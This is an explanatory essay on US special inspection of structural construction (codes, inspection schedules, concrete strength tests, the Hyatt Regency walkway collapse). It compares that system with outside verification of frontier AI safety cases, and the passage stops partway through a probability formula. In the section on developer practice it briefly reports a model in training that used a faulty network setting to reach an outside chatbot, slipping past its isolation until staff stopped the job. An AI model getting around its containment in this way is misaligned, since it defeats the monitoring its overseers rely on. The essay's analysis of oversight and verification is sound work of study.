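# Independent special inspection of construction, and whether third-party verifiers could check frontier AI systems against developers' safety cases

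## The people who design, build and check a building, and their counterparts in AI

In the United States, special inspection is the checking of structurally critical construction work by a qualified person who is independent of the contractor. During construction, the special inspector compares work such as welds, bolts, concrete and masonry with the drawings and specifications that the local authority has approved, and reports any mismatch. City or county inspectors still make their ordinary visits. The usual legal basis for special inspection is the International Building Code (IBC). Intertek's *The Importance of a Well-Defined Special Inspections Program, Part 1* (2021), a short guide from a testing company, quotes the code's definition: inspection of materials and components "requiring special expertise to ensure compliance with approved construction documents and referenced standards."

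The companies that build the most capable AI models also make safety claims that outsiders can rarely check. One proposed remedy is an independent verifier modeled on the special inspector. Whether that role would suit AI depends first on who does each job on a building site and who, if anyone, does the equivalent job in AI.

### A model code and five parties

The International Code Council, a US association that writes building codes, publishes the International Building Code (IBC) in successive editions. The newest, the *2027 International Building Code*, is due out in October 2026. The IBC is a model text with no legal force of its own. The Council's *Overview of the IBC*, a page from 2016, explains that a state or city adopts the code by law and may amend it. It lists the code as in use or adopted in all 50 states.

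The meaning of "in use" varies widely, as the American Wood Council's *Codes Adoption Map* also notes. The *Master I Code Adoption Chart* (2026) lists California and New York as using the 2024 edition in April 2026, while Texas and Indiana were still using the 2012 edition. Illinois and Colorado had no single edition for all buildings and left the choice largely to localities.

States and cities can amend even the model code's central rules, including who hires the inspection agency, so a rule in the model text may not hold in a given city. In Bellevue, Washington, the owner or the owner's agent, "other than the contractor," must hire the agency (*International Building Code Section 1704.2 amended*, Bellevue City Code). *Chapter 17 Special inspections and tests* of the Virginia Administrative Code has its own wording on independence, but it also requires the inspector to be separate from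 whoever is responsible for the physical construction. Chicago, by contrast, lets the contractor employ the agency.

Special inspection involves five parties. The owner pays for the building, approves the design and employs the others on the project, normally including the special inspector. The design professional is the licensed engineer or architect responsible for the design. According to the International Code Council's *Special Inspection Manual* (2024), this person lists the work that needs special inspection, with the type and extent of each check, before the permit is issued. When the inspector reports a defect that the contractor has not corrected, the design professional approves the remedy. The contractor constructs the building, tells the inspector when work is ready to inspect, and provides access to it.

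The building official is the public officer, usually of a city or county, who enforces the code. The official checks the drawings against the code before construction, issues the permit, approves the inspector for the job, and finally issues the certificate of occupancy that allows people to use the building.

The special inspector has the narrowest job of the five. The International Code Council's *B.4.1 Special Inspection Agreement*, a model contract, lists reading the approved plans first among the inspector's duties. *Special Inspection Program*, a guide for builders from the City of Palm Desert, California, lists the rest: observing the work, identifying each nonconforming item separately, reporting promptly to the building official and the design professional, and filing a final report.

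The approved construction documents connect the five. They are the drawings and specifications that the building official has accepted and that the contractor's work must match. The contractor can depart from them only if somebody submits the change and the official approves it.

### The vocabulary of AI safety claims

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier as systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, instead uses the amount of computation in training. According to a summary by TensorFeed, the threshold is 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties fall on companies whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The two tests can give different results, because an efficiently trained model might match the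 best while staying under the threshold, and a model over the threshold will eventually fall more than a year behind.

The developer is the company that trains a frontier model and decides whether to release it. Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which sets out the risks the company tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a given threshold of danger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023 and counted twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers the models that fall under California's law and the European Union's AI Act.

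A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use, whereas a framework consists of general rules. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries would be hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

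The risk report is a similar document. Under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on how large the risks from its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify them. It does not publish one for each new model, but it promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but added that they "still largely rely on self-reporting."

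A verifier is an outside party that checks a developer's safety claims. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification (confirming whether a specific claim is true) from evaluation (measuring or analyzing what a system or company is like). They want outside auditors to do both, with access to non-public information. At present, they write, developers grant such access mostly through one-off contracts and can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether others can read it.

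### One company in three roles

On a typical building project, the owner, the design professional and the contractor are different people with different interests. The owner does not want to pay for bad concrete, and the engineer does not want to be held responsible for a contractor's shortcuts. These interests don't make anyone honest, but they give several parties a reason to notice when something is wrong.

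An AI developer is owner, designer and contractor at once. It commissions the model, decides what it should be, trains it, and writes the safety framework that anybody would use to judge the result. Brundage and colleagues describe the conflict this creates, in which a company competing on capability, speed and market position must also decide when its own system is too risky to release.

The developer also decides when the rules change. Anthropic put five versions of its framework into effect between February and July 2026. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up as an additional overseer. Every revision may have had good reasons in such a fast-moving field, but a contractor who revised the drawings that often would have needed a public officer's approval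 each time.

The larger gap is that most countries have no AI equivalent of the building official, a public officer who approves the safety argument beforehand and decides whether the project may go ahead. Developers give that job to their own staff. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "make the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and decide whether to deploy. The board and the trust must also approve the report, but only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

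OpenAI's guidelines for training runs are stricter on paper. According to Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, a second staff member looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Giving several people a veto has some value, but they all work for OpenAI.

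The developers themselves do not claim this arrangement is ideal. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI was still asking the US Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Anthropic writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough. Judging the arguments resembles a building official's review of the plans.

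In construction, the contractor sometimes also owns the building. Intertek notes that the ban on the contractor hiring the special inspector does not apply in that case. An AI developer that hires its own reviewers is in a similar position to this owner-builder. But the owner-builder still needs a permit, an inspector whom the building official accepts, and a certificate at the end.

### Conformity and adequacy

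"Checking" can mean two different activities, and much of the disagreement about AI verifiers comes from confusing them. In a conformity check, someone compares a thing or a procedure with a given specification. In an adequacy check, someone judges whether the specification or the argument is good enough to make the thing safe.

When a pharmacist fills a prescription for thirty 10-milligram tablets, a colleague does a conformity check by counting the tablets and reading the strength off the label. This check can't show whether 10 milligrams is the right dose for the patient, which is a question of adequacy.

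The special inspector's work is almost entirely of the first kind. Before the inspector arrives, the committees that wrote the code and the engineer who designed the structure have dealt with adequacy, which means working out whether a building will stand up. The building official has also examined the drawings, but that review is a comparison too, of drawings with code. If the engineer specified a beam that is too weak and the official missed it, a special inspector could correctly pass every weld on that beam.

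Anthropic provides for both kinds of check. About once a year, it commissions a third party to review whether it followed its own main procedures. This is a conformity check, which the policy limits to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." Separately, outside reviewers may read a risk report and publish their view of its reasoning, which is much closer to a check of adequacy. The company must arrange this second review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge it. In both cases, the company makes the decisions and the reviewers can only comment. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment and says that there are no well-established organizations or procedures for it.

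The building code's counterpart to the yearly procedural review is its approval of steel fabrication shops, which is arguably not special inspection. A shop approved by the building official can work on its own premises without a special inspector. The approval rests on the shop's written procedures and quality manuals, with periodic audits. The shop then certifies its own work, but the building official is an outsider, and the shop did not itself approve the documents it certifies against. *The Steel Fabrication Shop and Special Inspections Conundrum* (2026) ranks the two code sections behind this arrangement as probably the most ambiguous in the IBC.

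### The argument from special inspection to AI

The case for an AI counterpart of the special inspector starts from an account of why special inspection works. It protects the public because:

1. there is an approved specification to check the work against;
2. the inspector can see the work and measure it against pass marks;
3. the inspector is independent of the builder;
4. the inspector is qualified;
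5. a bad finding can stop the work.

The argument is that if AI can meet the same five conditions, a verifier could check a frontier model before its release, as a special inspector checks a building before people move in.

Under the model code, the building official can stop work, but the special inspector can only report, so Premise 5 is easy to misread.

The argument is reasonable, but it can fail in more than one way. Most obviously, AI may not meet one of its conditions, perhaps because there is nothing definite to check against or nobody qualified to do the checking. Brundage and colleagues, who favor auditing, say that it needs a meaningful set of standards to audit against and strong incentives for companies to comply.

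A less obvious failure is that the five conditions might omit something that provides much of the protection, probably the adequacy of the standard being checked against. In premise 1, "approved" stands for a building code, a licensed engineer and a public officer's review of the drawings, and all of that work is finished before the inspector arrives on site. A verifier who had only the developer's own framework could confirm that the company had followed it exactly, and the model might still be dangerous.

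Construction does not fully meet the five conditions either. In Chicago, contractors may employ the agencies that inspect their work. This fits poorly with premise 3, but the city still counts it as special inspection. So a shortfall in AI on one condition would not by itself invalidate the comparison. The size of the shortfall would matter, and so would anything that made up for it.

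## How a special inspection is carried out

Chapter 17 of the IBC sets out the procedure for special inspection. In the 2024 edition, it starts before the building official issues a permit, with a list of every check the building will need. It ends with a signed report that the official reviews before letting people move in. How far AI falls short of the five conditions depends on what this procedure requires.

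### Planning the inspections

The design professional's list of checks is called the statement of special inspections. The permit applicant submits it with the drawings. It specifies the type and extent of each check, and whether the inspector has to stay throughout or can visit periodically. A building exposed to high winds or earthquakes may need extra entries for the parts that resist those forces. The statement also lists any parts not yet designed when the owner applies, such as roof trusses that a supplier will design, so that a supplement can cover them later.

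The main part of the statement is a schedule of inspection tasks. *Special Inspections Aknowledgement* (2024), a packet from the City of Newnan, Georgia, includes a blank eleven-page schedule. Each row is a task, with columns for whether it applies to this building, how much inspection it needs, who will do it and when that person finished. The design professional fills in every column except the last before the city issues the permit. The inspector initials and dates a row after doing that task for the last time on the project.

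One building can have several special inspectors. In the packet's example, a testing agency checks the welds, a structural engineer checks the steel connections, and an architect checks the exterior insulation. If the owner changes agencies halfway through, or the contractor switches to another material, the schedule has to change.

The owner hires the agency, and the building official must approve it. The *2018 Special Inspection Study Companion*, an exam guide from the International Code Council (ICC), recommends identifying the agency to the official before any work begins, or at the latest just before the part of the job that the agency will inspect. Contractors who build the parts that resist wind and earthquakes also sign a statement acknowledging the special requirements and naming the people in their own firm who will control the work.

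A meeting usually follows. The IBC doesn't require one, but the International Code Council notes in its manual that more and more local authorities do. The meeting's most useful result is a set of hold points, stages where the contractor must wait. At each one, the special inspector does the required check, and then the building department does its own inspection and gives permission to continue. The department's inspector should not sign off on such work unless the special inspector agrees.

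### Work that needs no special inspector

Many small buildings need no special inspection. Under the 2018 edition of the IBC, the building official could excuse minor work. Garages, sheds and similar outbuildings belonging to homes were exempt unless the official decided otherwise. The code also exempted the parts of a structure that followed its ready-made rules for light wood or steel framing.

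The Washington Association of Building Officials (WABO) lists several narrower exemptions for particular materials in its handbook for inspectors. Concrete footings for buildings of three stories or less can be exempt, as can slabs that carry no structural load. Wood walls that brace a building against wind or earthquakes are exempt if the nails along the panel edges are more than 4 inches apart. Closer nailing usually means that the engineer is relying on the wall to resist large forces.

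States can widen the exemptions. The Virginia Administrative Code exempts most houses, as well as one-story buildings less than 20 feet high with no more than 5,000 square feet of floor. Building officials there may also waive special inspection altogether.

The official can also require special inspection of work that wouldn't otherwise need it, if the contractor plans to use a material that the code doesn't cover or an ordinary material in an unusual design. Novel construction tends to get more checking than familiar, small-scale construction.

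### Continuous and periodic inspection

The code has two levels of attendance. During continuous special inspection, the inspector is present whenever and wherever the work is under way. During periodic special inspection, the inspector visits intermittently and may inspect work in progress or finished work. The California Division of the State Architect's *Initial Express Terms for Proposed Building Standards* (2024), a draft of state rules based on the IBC, includes both definitions and adds that a periodic inspector must be present when the work is complete.

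The choice between continuous and periodic inspection seems to depend mostly on whether an inspector can tell from the finished work how the crew did it. In some steel joints with high-strength bolts, for example, the bolts only have to be snug, and periodic inspection is enough. In others, the crew must tighten each bolt until it stretches slightly and clamps the steel together, and a bolt that is too loose can look exactly like a correctly tightened one.

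For these tighter joints, the City of Newnan schedule sets the level of inspection by the method of tightening. One method is to turn the nut a fixed amount past snug. If the crew first draws matching marks on the assembly, anyone can see later how far the nut has turned, so periodic inspection is enough. The inspector has to watch the tightening if the crew doesn't make the marks, or if it uses a calibrated wrench, which leaves no such evidence. Bolts with an end that twists off at the right tension need only periodic inspection.

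Deep foundations need continuous inspection. When a crew hammers a pile into the ground, the inspector records the number of blows for each foot of depth, the final level of the tip and any damage. When the crew drills a shaft and fills it with concrete, the inspector checks its position, its diameter and the ground at the bottom, then records how much concrete went in. A volume well below that of the hole suggests soil has fallen in. The finished foundation is buried, so any later dispute about it will depend largely on these records.

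Concrete work requires both levels of inspection. The Georgia Department of Community Affairs' *IBC 2024-30*, the state's version of the code's table for concrete, requires continuous inspection when the concrete is placed and when specimens are made for strength tests. It requires only periodic inspection of the steel reinforcement, the wooden or metal forms and the curing temperature.

Sprayed fireproofing, the coating that keeps structural steel from overheating in a fire, needs periodic inspection. The inspector checks the surface underneath, then the coating's thickness, density and adhesion. The inspector checks again after other trades have roughed in the wiring, pipes and sprinklers but before the steel is hidden, because electricians and plumbers sometimes scrape the coating off to attach their own work.

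ICC's *Statement of Special Inspections*, a model form for local authorities, marks each structural welding task "observe" or "perform." The task lists and terms come from AISC 360, the American steel industry's main building standard. Inspectors carry out "observe" tasks at random, without making the welders wait, and "perform" tasks on every welded joint. While the welder works, the special inspector mostly observes, checking details such as whether the steel was preheated and how fast the welder moves along the joint. Afterwards, the inspector must check the size, length and location of every weld and look for cracks, poor fusion and pores.

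Technicians use ultrasound to find flaws inside the metal. For buildings on which many lives depend, such as fire stations and large assembly halls, Newnan's schedule requires ultrasonic tests on every weld of one critical type in steel at least 5/16 of an inch thick. For ordinary buildings, it requires tests on at least 10 percent of those welds.

Sampling is common elsewhere too. Where pipes and cables pass through a fire-resistant wall, workers seal the gap with a material called firestop. Under the ICC form, the inspector either watches workers install at least 10 percent of each type of seal or cuts open at least 2 percent of the finished seals on each floor. If a seal fails, the contractor repairs or replaces it and the inspector examines one more of the same type.

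Instructions sometimes differ on whether an inspector must be present throughout the work. For a catch-all category of welds on reinforcing bars, the Newnan schedule requires continuous inspection, while the Georgia Department of Community Affairs table requires only periodic inspection. Continuous inspection would satisfy both.

The code sometimes requires an inspection without defining what the inspector should do. *Special Inspections for Connections, Fastening, and Anchorages* (Dunham and Guglielmo), a proposal from a national body of structural engineers for the code's 2027 edition, identifies this problem for the end connections of open-web steel joists, which are light trusses that hold up floors and roofs. The code refers the inspector to an industry standard, but that standard has no inspection tasks for those connections. The proposal would add a general list of what to inspect,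 including materials, dimensions, fasteners and tightening.

### Before the concrete goes in

Concrete resists crushing well but cracks easily when something pulls on it. Steel bars inside it carry the pull, but a bar that sits a few inches too low or too high in a slab may do very little. Once the crew has poured the concrete, nobody can see the bars. Scanners can find them in hardened concrete, but with less certainty than someone measuring with a tape before the pour.

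The inspector checks the reinforcing bars before concrete covers them, comparing their size, number, spacing and position with the approved drawings. This inspection is periodic because the bars stay where the workers tied them, so one visit at the right moment can cover the whole arrangement. The inspector has to be present for the pour, however, and watches how the crew places the concrete. During the pour, somebody from the inspection agency also measures the concrete's temperature, air content and slump, which is how far a cone of wet concrete sags when the mold comes off.

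The contractor therefore has to notify the inspector before the work is covered, and the hold points exist largely to make sure this happens. Under the IBC, if a part fails the building department's inspection, the contractor can't cover it until the building official allows it.

Crews sometimes cover work before anyone has inspected it. When this happens in Newnan, the design professional and the building official must hear about it immediately. They may allow a late inspection, on whatever terms the design professional thinks will give adequate assurance. That could mean scanning a wall or breaking part of it open, and either would cost far more than the missed inspection.

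### What happens to a defect

Suppose the drawings for a wall show a steel bar every 8 inches, and the inspector finds one every 12. The inspector tells the contractor at once. If the crew adds the missing bars before the concrete is poured, the inspector checks the steel again and closes the issue.

Defects stay on record even when the contractor fixes them promptly. Under ICC's *Special Inspection Agreement*, the written report on each defect gives its exact location, the relevant detail in the drawings, whom the inspector told and how, and what the contractor did about it. WABO also wants a separate log of defects posted at the site.

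If the contractor does nothing, the inspector must notify both the design professional and the building official. In Washington State, WABO's handbook requires the inspector to do this immediately, by telephone or in person. Newnan allows until the end of that phase of the work, but a warning about reinforcement would be nearly useless after the concrete is poured, which may be the next morning.

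The design professional decides on the remedy. They can insist on the missing bars, or calculate whether the wall would be strong enough with bars 12 inches apart and, if so, change the drawings. The design professional must put that change in writing, and the building official must approve it, as with any other change. The inspector cannot make the exception, even if it looks sensible.

The building official can refuse to let the contractor cover the wall or move on to the next stage. If that fails, the official can issue a stop-work order.

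How often the official receives reports varies. Under the ICC agreement, the inspector writes a report for every visit and sends it directly to the official and the design professional, in weekly batches if the official prefers. In Newnan, the daily reports go to the design professional and the contractor. The official gets interim reports, which the form allows to arrive monthly or only on completion. An official who chose the longest interval would depend on the inspector to alert them to anything the contractor had refused to fix.

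### A concrete test that fails

Concrete arrives at the site wet and takes weeks to reach its intended strength. Someone from the inspection agency therefore fills cylindrical molds with concrete from the delivery, and a laboratory crushes the hardened cylinders, usually 28 days later, to measure their strength. The IBC's table for concrete requires these specimens but refers to ACI 318, the American Concrete Institute's code for structural concrete, for the criteria for passing.

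In ACI 318, a "strength test" is the average result from at least two standard cylinders, or three smaller ones, all made from the same sample. For concrete with a specified strength of up to 5,000 pounds per square inch (psi), the results have to meet two conditions:

1. the average of any three tests in a row is at least the specified strength;
2. no single test is more than 500 psi below the specified strength.

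Suppose the engineer specified 4,000 psi, and four successive tests came out like this:

| Test | Result (psi) | Average of the latest three (psi) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,250 | – |
| 2 | 4,100 | – |
| 3 | 3,700 | 4,017 |
| 4 | 4,050 | 3,950 |

The weakest result, 3,700 psi, is 300 psi below the specified strength, which the second condition allows. The first condition also holds after the third test, because the average is still slightly above 4,000 psi. The fourth result is above the specified strength, but it replaces the strong first result in the average, which drops to 50 psi below 4,000. The first condition is then no longer met, so the concrete fails.

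When the average strength of the concrete falls short, ACI 318 requires steps to make later batches stronger, but the shortfall doesn't by itself mean that anybody has to tear the concrete out. The supplier might use more cement or less water, or the contractor might stop drivers from adding water to the mix on site.

ACI 318 requires an investigation of the concrete already in the building if a single test is more than 500 psi below the specified strength, which here means below 3,500 psi, or if cylinders stored on site show that the crew cured the concrete badly. Neither has happened in this example, so the code does not require drilling into the structure. The design professional might still want to know more about the concrete that the third test represents.

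If the weakest result had been 3,400 psi, the investigation would have gone further. If it confirmed that the concrete was probably weak, and calculations showed that the structure had lost a significant part of its capacity to carry load, a crew could then drill three cores, which are cylinders of hardened concrete, from the area in question. The cores pass if they average at least 85 percent of the specified strength and none is below 75 percent. For 4,000 psi concrete, those limits are 3,400 and 3,000 psi, so cores of 3,600, 3,450 and 3,200 psi, which average 3,417, would pass.

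The required strengths are lower for cores because drilling disturbs the concrete, and because concrete in a building rarely cures as well as a cylinder in a laboratory. If the cores also failed, the remaining choices would include loading the structure to see how it behaves, strengthening it or replacing it.

For projects where nobody inspects continuously at the plant that mixes the concrete, draft rules from the California Division of the State Architect require an inspector on site to log each truck, its load, its arrival time and roughly where the crew placed the concrete. Without such a log, a low strength result would be hard to trace to a particular wall.

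The 28-day wait for a result is also awkward, because the contractor may have built another floor or two on top by then. One partial safeguard is a separate strength check before the crew removes the temporary props from beams and slabs. The ICC form requires this check to use cylinders cured on site, in the same weather as the building.

### The final report

When the work is finished, each special inspector or agency signs a final report. Under the ICC agreement, the signer declares that the inspector carried out and reported every inspection and test on the statement, and that the work, to the best of the inspector's knowledge, matches the approved plans and specifications. The report must also list anything that doesn't match, anything unresolved, and any gaps in the inspection itself, such as a missed visit or a periodic inspection where the statement called for a continuous one. The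 official therefore hears again about any defect that nobody fixed.

Newnan's form is more cautious. The signer states that the inspections assigned to that agent "have been completed in accordance with the Contract Documents," and that the contractor has corrected the outstanding defects. This covers only the inspections and the known defects, so a reader has to infer that the rest of the building matches the drawings. That inference is usually fair, but the ICC wording requires the inspector to state it explicitly.

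If several agents worked on the building, each files a separate report, and the city considers the program incomplete until it has them all. The official should not issue the certificate of occupancy before reviewing and approving the final report. Newnan applies this to each phase of a project built in phases.

The signature covers less than an owner might assume. The inspector saw only some of the work marked for periodic inspection, and only a sample of the firestops. On Newnan's form, the contractor remains responsible for following the contract documents and solely responsible for construction methods and site safety. The inspector also doesn't vouch for the design, which the engineer and the building official settled before the inspector arrived.

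## What the work is checked against: approved drawings and safety cases

A special inspector who finds a steel bar every 12 inches in a wall, where the drawings show one every 8, doesn't need to know why the engineer chose 8. The building code sets the loads the wall must carry, and design standards such as ACI 318 give the formulas for turning those loads into bar sizes and spacings. A licensed engineer applies the formulas to the wall, and the building official's staff check the drawings against the code before the city issues a permit. This work reduces the question of whether the wall is strong enough to whether it has a bar every 8 inches, which a trained person can check with a tape measure.

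The pass marks for tests also come from judgments about adequacy made in advance. ACI 318 lets a single test of 4,000 psi concrete fall up to 500 psi short because a committee of engineers decided that this much scatter was tolerable. The committee wrote that decision down as a number, so the inspector only has to compare the test result with it.

Premise 1, that there is an approved specification to check the work against, therefore assumes that someone competent did the calculations. It seems nobody did them for one steel connection in a Kansas City hotel.

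### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On July 17, 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, which had been open for about a year. The collapse killed 114 people, according to *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*, a case study on engineering.com. The mayor asked the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, to find the cause, and it reported its findings in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982). The Bureau's engineers weighed the debris and tested copies of the failed connection. They also studied a videotape that a television crew had shot minutes before the collapse, and estimated that 63 people were on the two walkways.

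The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one, and both hung from the roof on steel rods. The rods passed through hollow steel box beams that ran across the underside of each walkway, and each beam rested on a nut and washer.

The drawings that the city had approved showed continuous rods, running from the roof through the fourth-floor beams and down to the second-floor beams. Suppose each walkway puts a load W on one of these rods. The forces are then:

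- W on the nut under the second-floor beam;
- W on the nut under the fourth-floor beam;
- 2W in the rod above both of them.

The steel fabricator's shop drawings, which show a workshop how to make and assemble each piece, replaced every long rod with two shorter ones. The upper rod ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam, and the lower rod from the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam. The second-floor walkway now hung from the fourth-floor beam, and the forces changed:

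- W on the nut under the second-floor beam, as before;
- 2W on the nut under the fourth-floor beam, which now held up both walkways;
- 2W in the upper rod, as before.

Two people hanging from a rope put the same weight on it whether each grips the rope or the lower one clings to the upper one's legs. But in the second case, the upper person's hands have to hold twice as much. The nut under the fourth-floor beam at the Hyatt had to hold twice as much for the same reason.

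The Bureau compared the connection with what the Kansas City Building Code required. At the time of the collapse, the greatest load on any fourth-floor connection was only 31 percent of what a connection designed to the code should have been able to carry before failing. The original design, with continuous rods, would also have fallen short, with about 60 percent of the capacity expected under the code. The two figures are consistent, because doubling the load on a connection with 60 percent of the strength it needs leaves it with only about 30 percent.

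A special inspector who compared the finished steel with the shop drawings would have found the two sets of rods that the drawings showed. The welds and nuts would probably have passed too, since the Bureau found that neither workmanship nor materials played a significant role in starting the collapse. The inspector could have honestly reported that the work matched the drawings, even though the walkways could barely hold up their own weight.

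An inspector working from the city-approved drawings would have found two rods on the site where the drawings showed one. Under today's model code, the inspector would report that mismatch to the design professional if the contractor didn't correct it. But the shop drawings carried stamps indicating that the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect had reviewed them. The engineering firm WJE writes that someone approved the change over the phone and that nobody analyzed or tested it. The engineering.com case study says that what the fabricator and the engineer told each other is disputed. A formal report might have prompted the engineer to do the missing calculation, or the engineer might have replied that the change already had a stamp.

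According to the Bureau, the connections would have held that evening's load if the contractor had gone back to continuous rods. A check against the original drawings might therefore have saved those lives. But the walkways would still have violated the building code, and an inspector checking only against those drawings would have had no reason to object.

WJE repeats a report that a worker covering the walkways with drywall noticed a box beam bending, which may have been another warning. A good inspector might have reported the bending even if every part matched the drawings, because people on a site notice things that aren't on their list. But a safety system shouldn't depend on them doing so.

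### The parts of a safety case

For an AI system, the closest substitute for approved drawings is probably the developer's safety case, which consists of a top claim, subclaims, evidence and the argument that connects them. A verifier would have no drawings to compare with the finished model, because developers choose the training data and methods but don't specify the model part by part, the way an engineer specifies a beam.

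In a safety case for an aircraft engine, for example, the top claim is that the engine is safe to use on a certain aircraft. Subclaims divide this into smaller statements that somebody can examine, such as that the engine will not break apart dangerously if it hits a bird. The evidence might be tests in which engineers fire dead birds into a running engine. The argument is the reasoning that connects those tests to the subclaim, for instance that the birds were as heavy and as fast as any the engine is likely to meet. Engineers often draw the case as a tree, with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the ends of the branches.

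*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other fields followed, including healthcare, car manufacturing and high-rise building safety. Traditionally, engineers start a safety case when development begins and keep it up to date until they retire the system.

Three papers from 2024 applied safety cases to frontier AI. Clymer and colleagues set out the main kinds of argument a developer could make. Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, started from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and offered safety cases as one way to do this. Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities.

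Most of the arguments belong to one of three kinds, and a single case can combine them:

- The model lacks the ability. It couldn't do serious harm, or give serious help to someone who wanted to, even if people tried hard to make it.
- Safeguards contain the model. It may have the ability, but isolation, filters and monitoring prevent the harm.
- The model can be trusted. It has both the ability and the opportunity, and it still behaves as the developer intends.

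Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, are critical of how AI researchers have used the method so far. In the cyber template, for example, they found evidence attached directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without the argument that should have connected the two. That argument would explain why a test result is relevant to an attack.

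They also warn of "paper safety," in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision its writers have already made. The stamps on the Hyatt shop drawings seem to have worked much like this. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, goes further and argues that developers should focus on collecting evidence, because safety cases worsen people's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is what a proper safety case is for.

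### What developers do now

The argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability is the simplest to test, but it stops holding as models improve. For cyberattacks, it no longer holds at the frontier. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, and that it could do so without a person guiding each step if given the right tools and access. OpenAI therefore has to base its safety case for Astra on safeguards or on the model's trustworthiness.

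Feakins and colleagues note that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, but object that most work on AI safety cases concentrates on the moment of release. An aircraft is safe to fly because its engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and passing tests without crashing is only part of the evidence.

OpenAI has since moved some way toward this view. In late September 2026, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company was still writing the framework for this documentation.

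OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, covers the process from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to outsiders. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short of the company's standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

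The kind of argument changes from one stage to the next. OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on a model's good behavior alone to prevent harm, so during research it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees start using the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. From then on, the case depends more on how the model behaves.

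Some of these safeguards are specific enough for an outsider to inspect. OpenAI commits to stopping a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and a verifier could test that by timing it. It is harder to judge whether 35 seconds is fast enough. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay comes from the way the system temporarily stores permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. The figure therefore describes what the system can currently do. Engineers who specify 4,000 psi concrete calculate that strength from the loads on the building, but nobody seems to have derived the 35-second limit from the harm a model could do in that time.

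An incident from September shows how the two kinds of check can overlap. A model in training exploited a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. A verifier checking conformity with a complete network specification might have found the faulty setting. If the specification didn't mention that route out, somebody would have had to ask whether the specification itself was good enough.

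### A worked case: help with a cyberattack

Suppose a developer wants to release a model far less capable than Astra through a paid online service. The top claim in its safety case is that the model can't give serious help to someone attacking a company's network. As evidence, the developer had the model attempt 40 simulated break-ins, ten times each. The model succeeded at least once on two of them, or 5 percent. Under the developer's own framework, any score below 10 percent counts as low risk.

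The case depends on five statements, and a verifier could examine each of them:

| Statement | What the verifier would do | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tested the same model that it will release | Compare digital fingerprints of the two models, and check their settings and tools | Conformity |
| The developer ran the tests as described | Read the logs and repeat some of the tests | Conformity |
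| The tests cover the threat | Compare the 40 tasks with what attackers do | Adequacy |
| The developer tried hard enough to draw out the ability | Try to get a higher score | Adequacy |
| A low score means low risk | Work out what an attacker could do with such a model | Adequacy |

The conformity checks are worth doing. A developer in a hurry might test one version, train it for a few more weeks, and release the result, and comparing the files would reveal the change. A verifier could also see, without knowing much about cyberattacks, that the logs contain six attempts at each task when the report describes ten.

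Coverage is harder to check. If every simulated break-in starts with the attacker already inside the network, the score shows little about whether the model can help someone get in, for example by writing a convincing email to an employee. The verifier would have to know how real attacks unfold and decide which gaps in the tests matter.

The effort that the developer put in can change the result a great deal. Suppose that, on a certain task, the model has a 2 percent chance of success each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

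1 − 0.98^n

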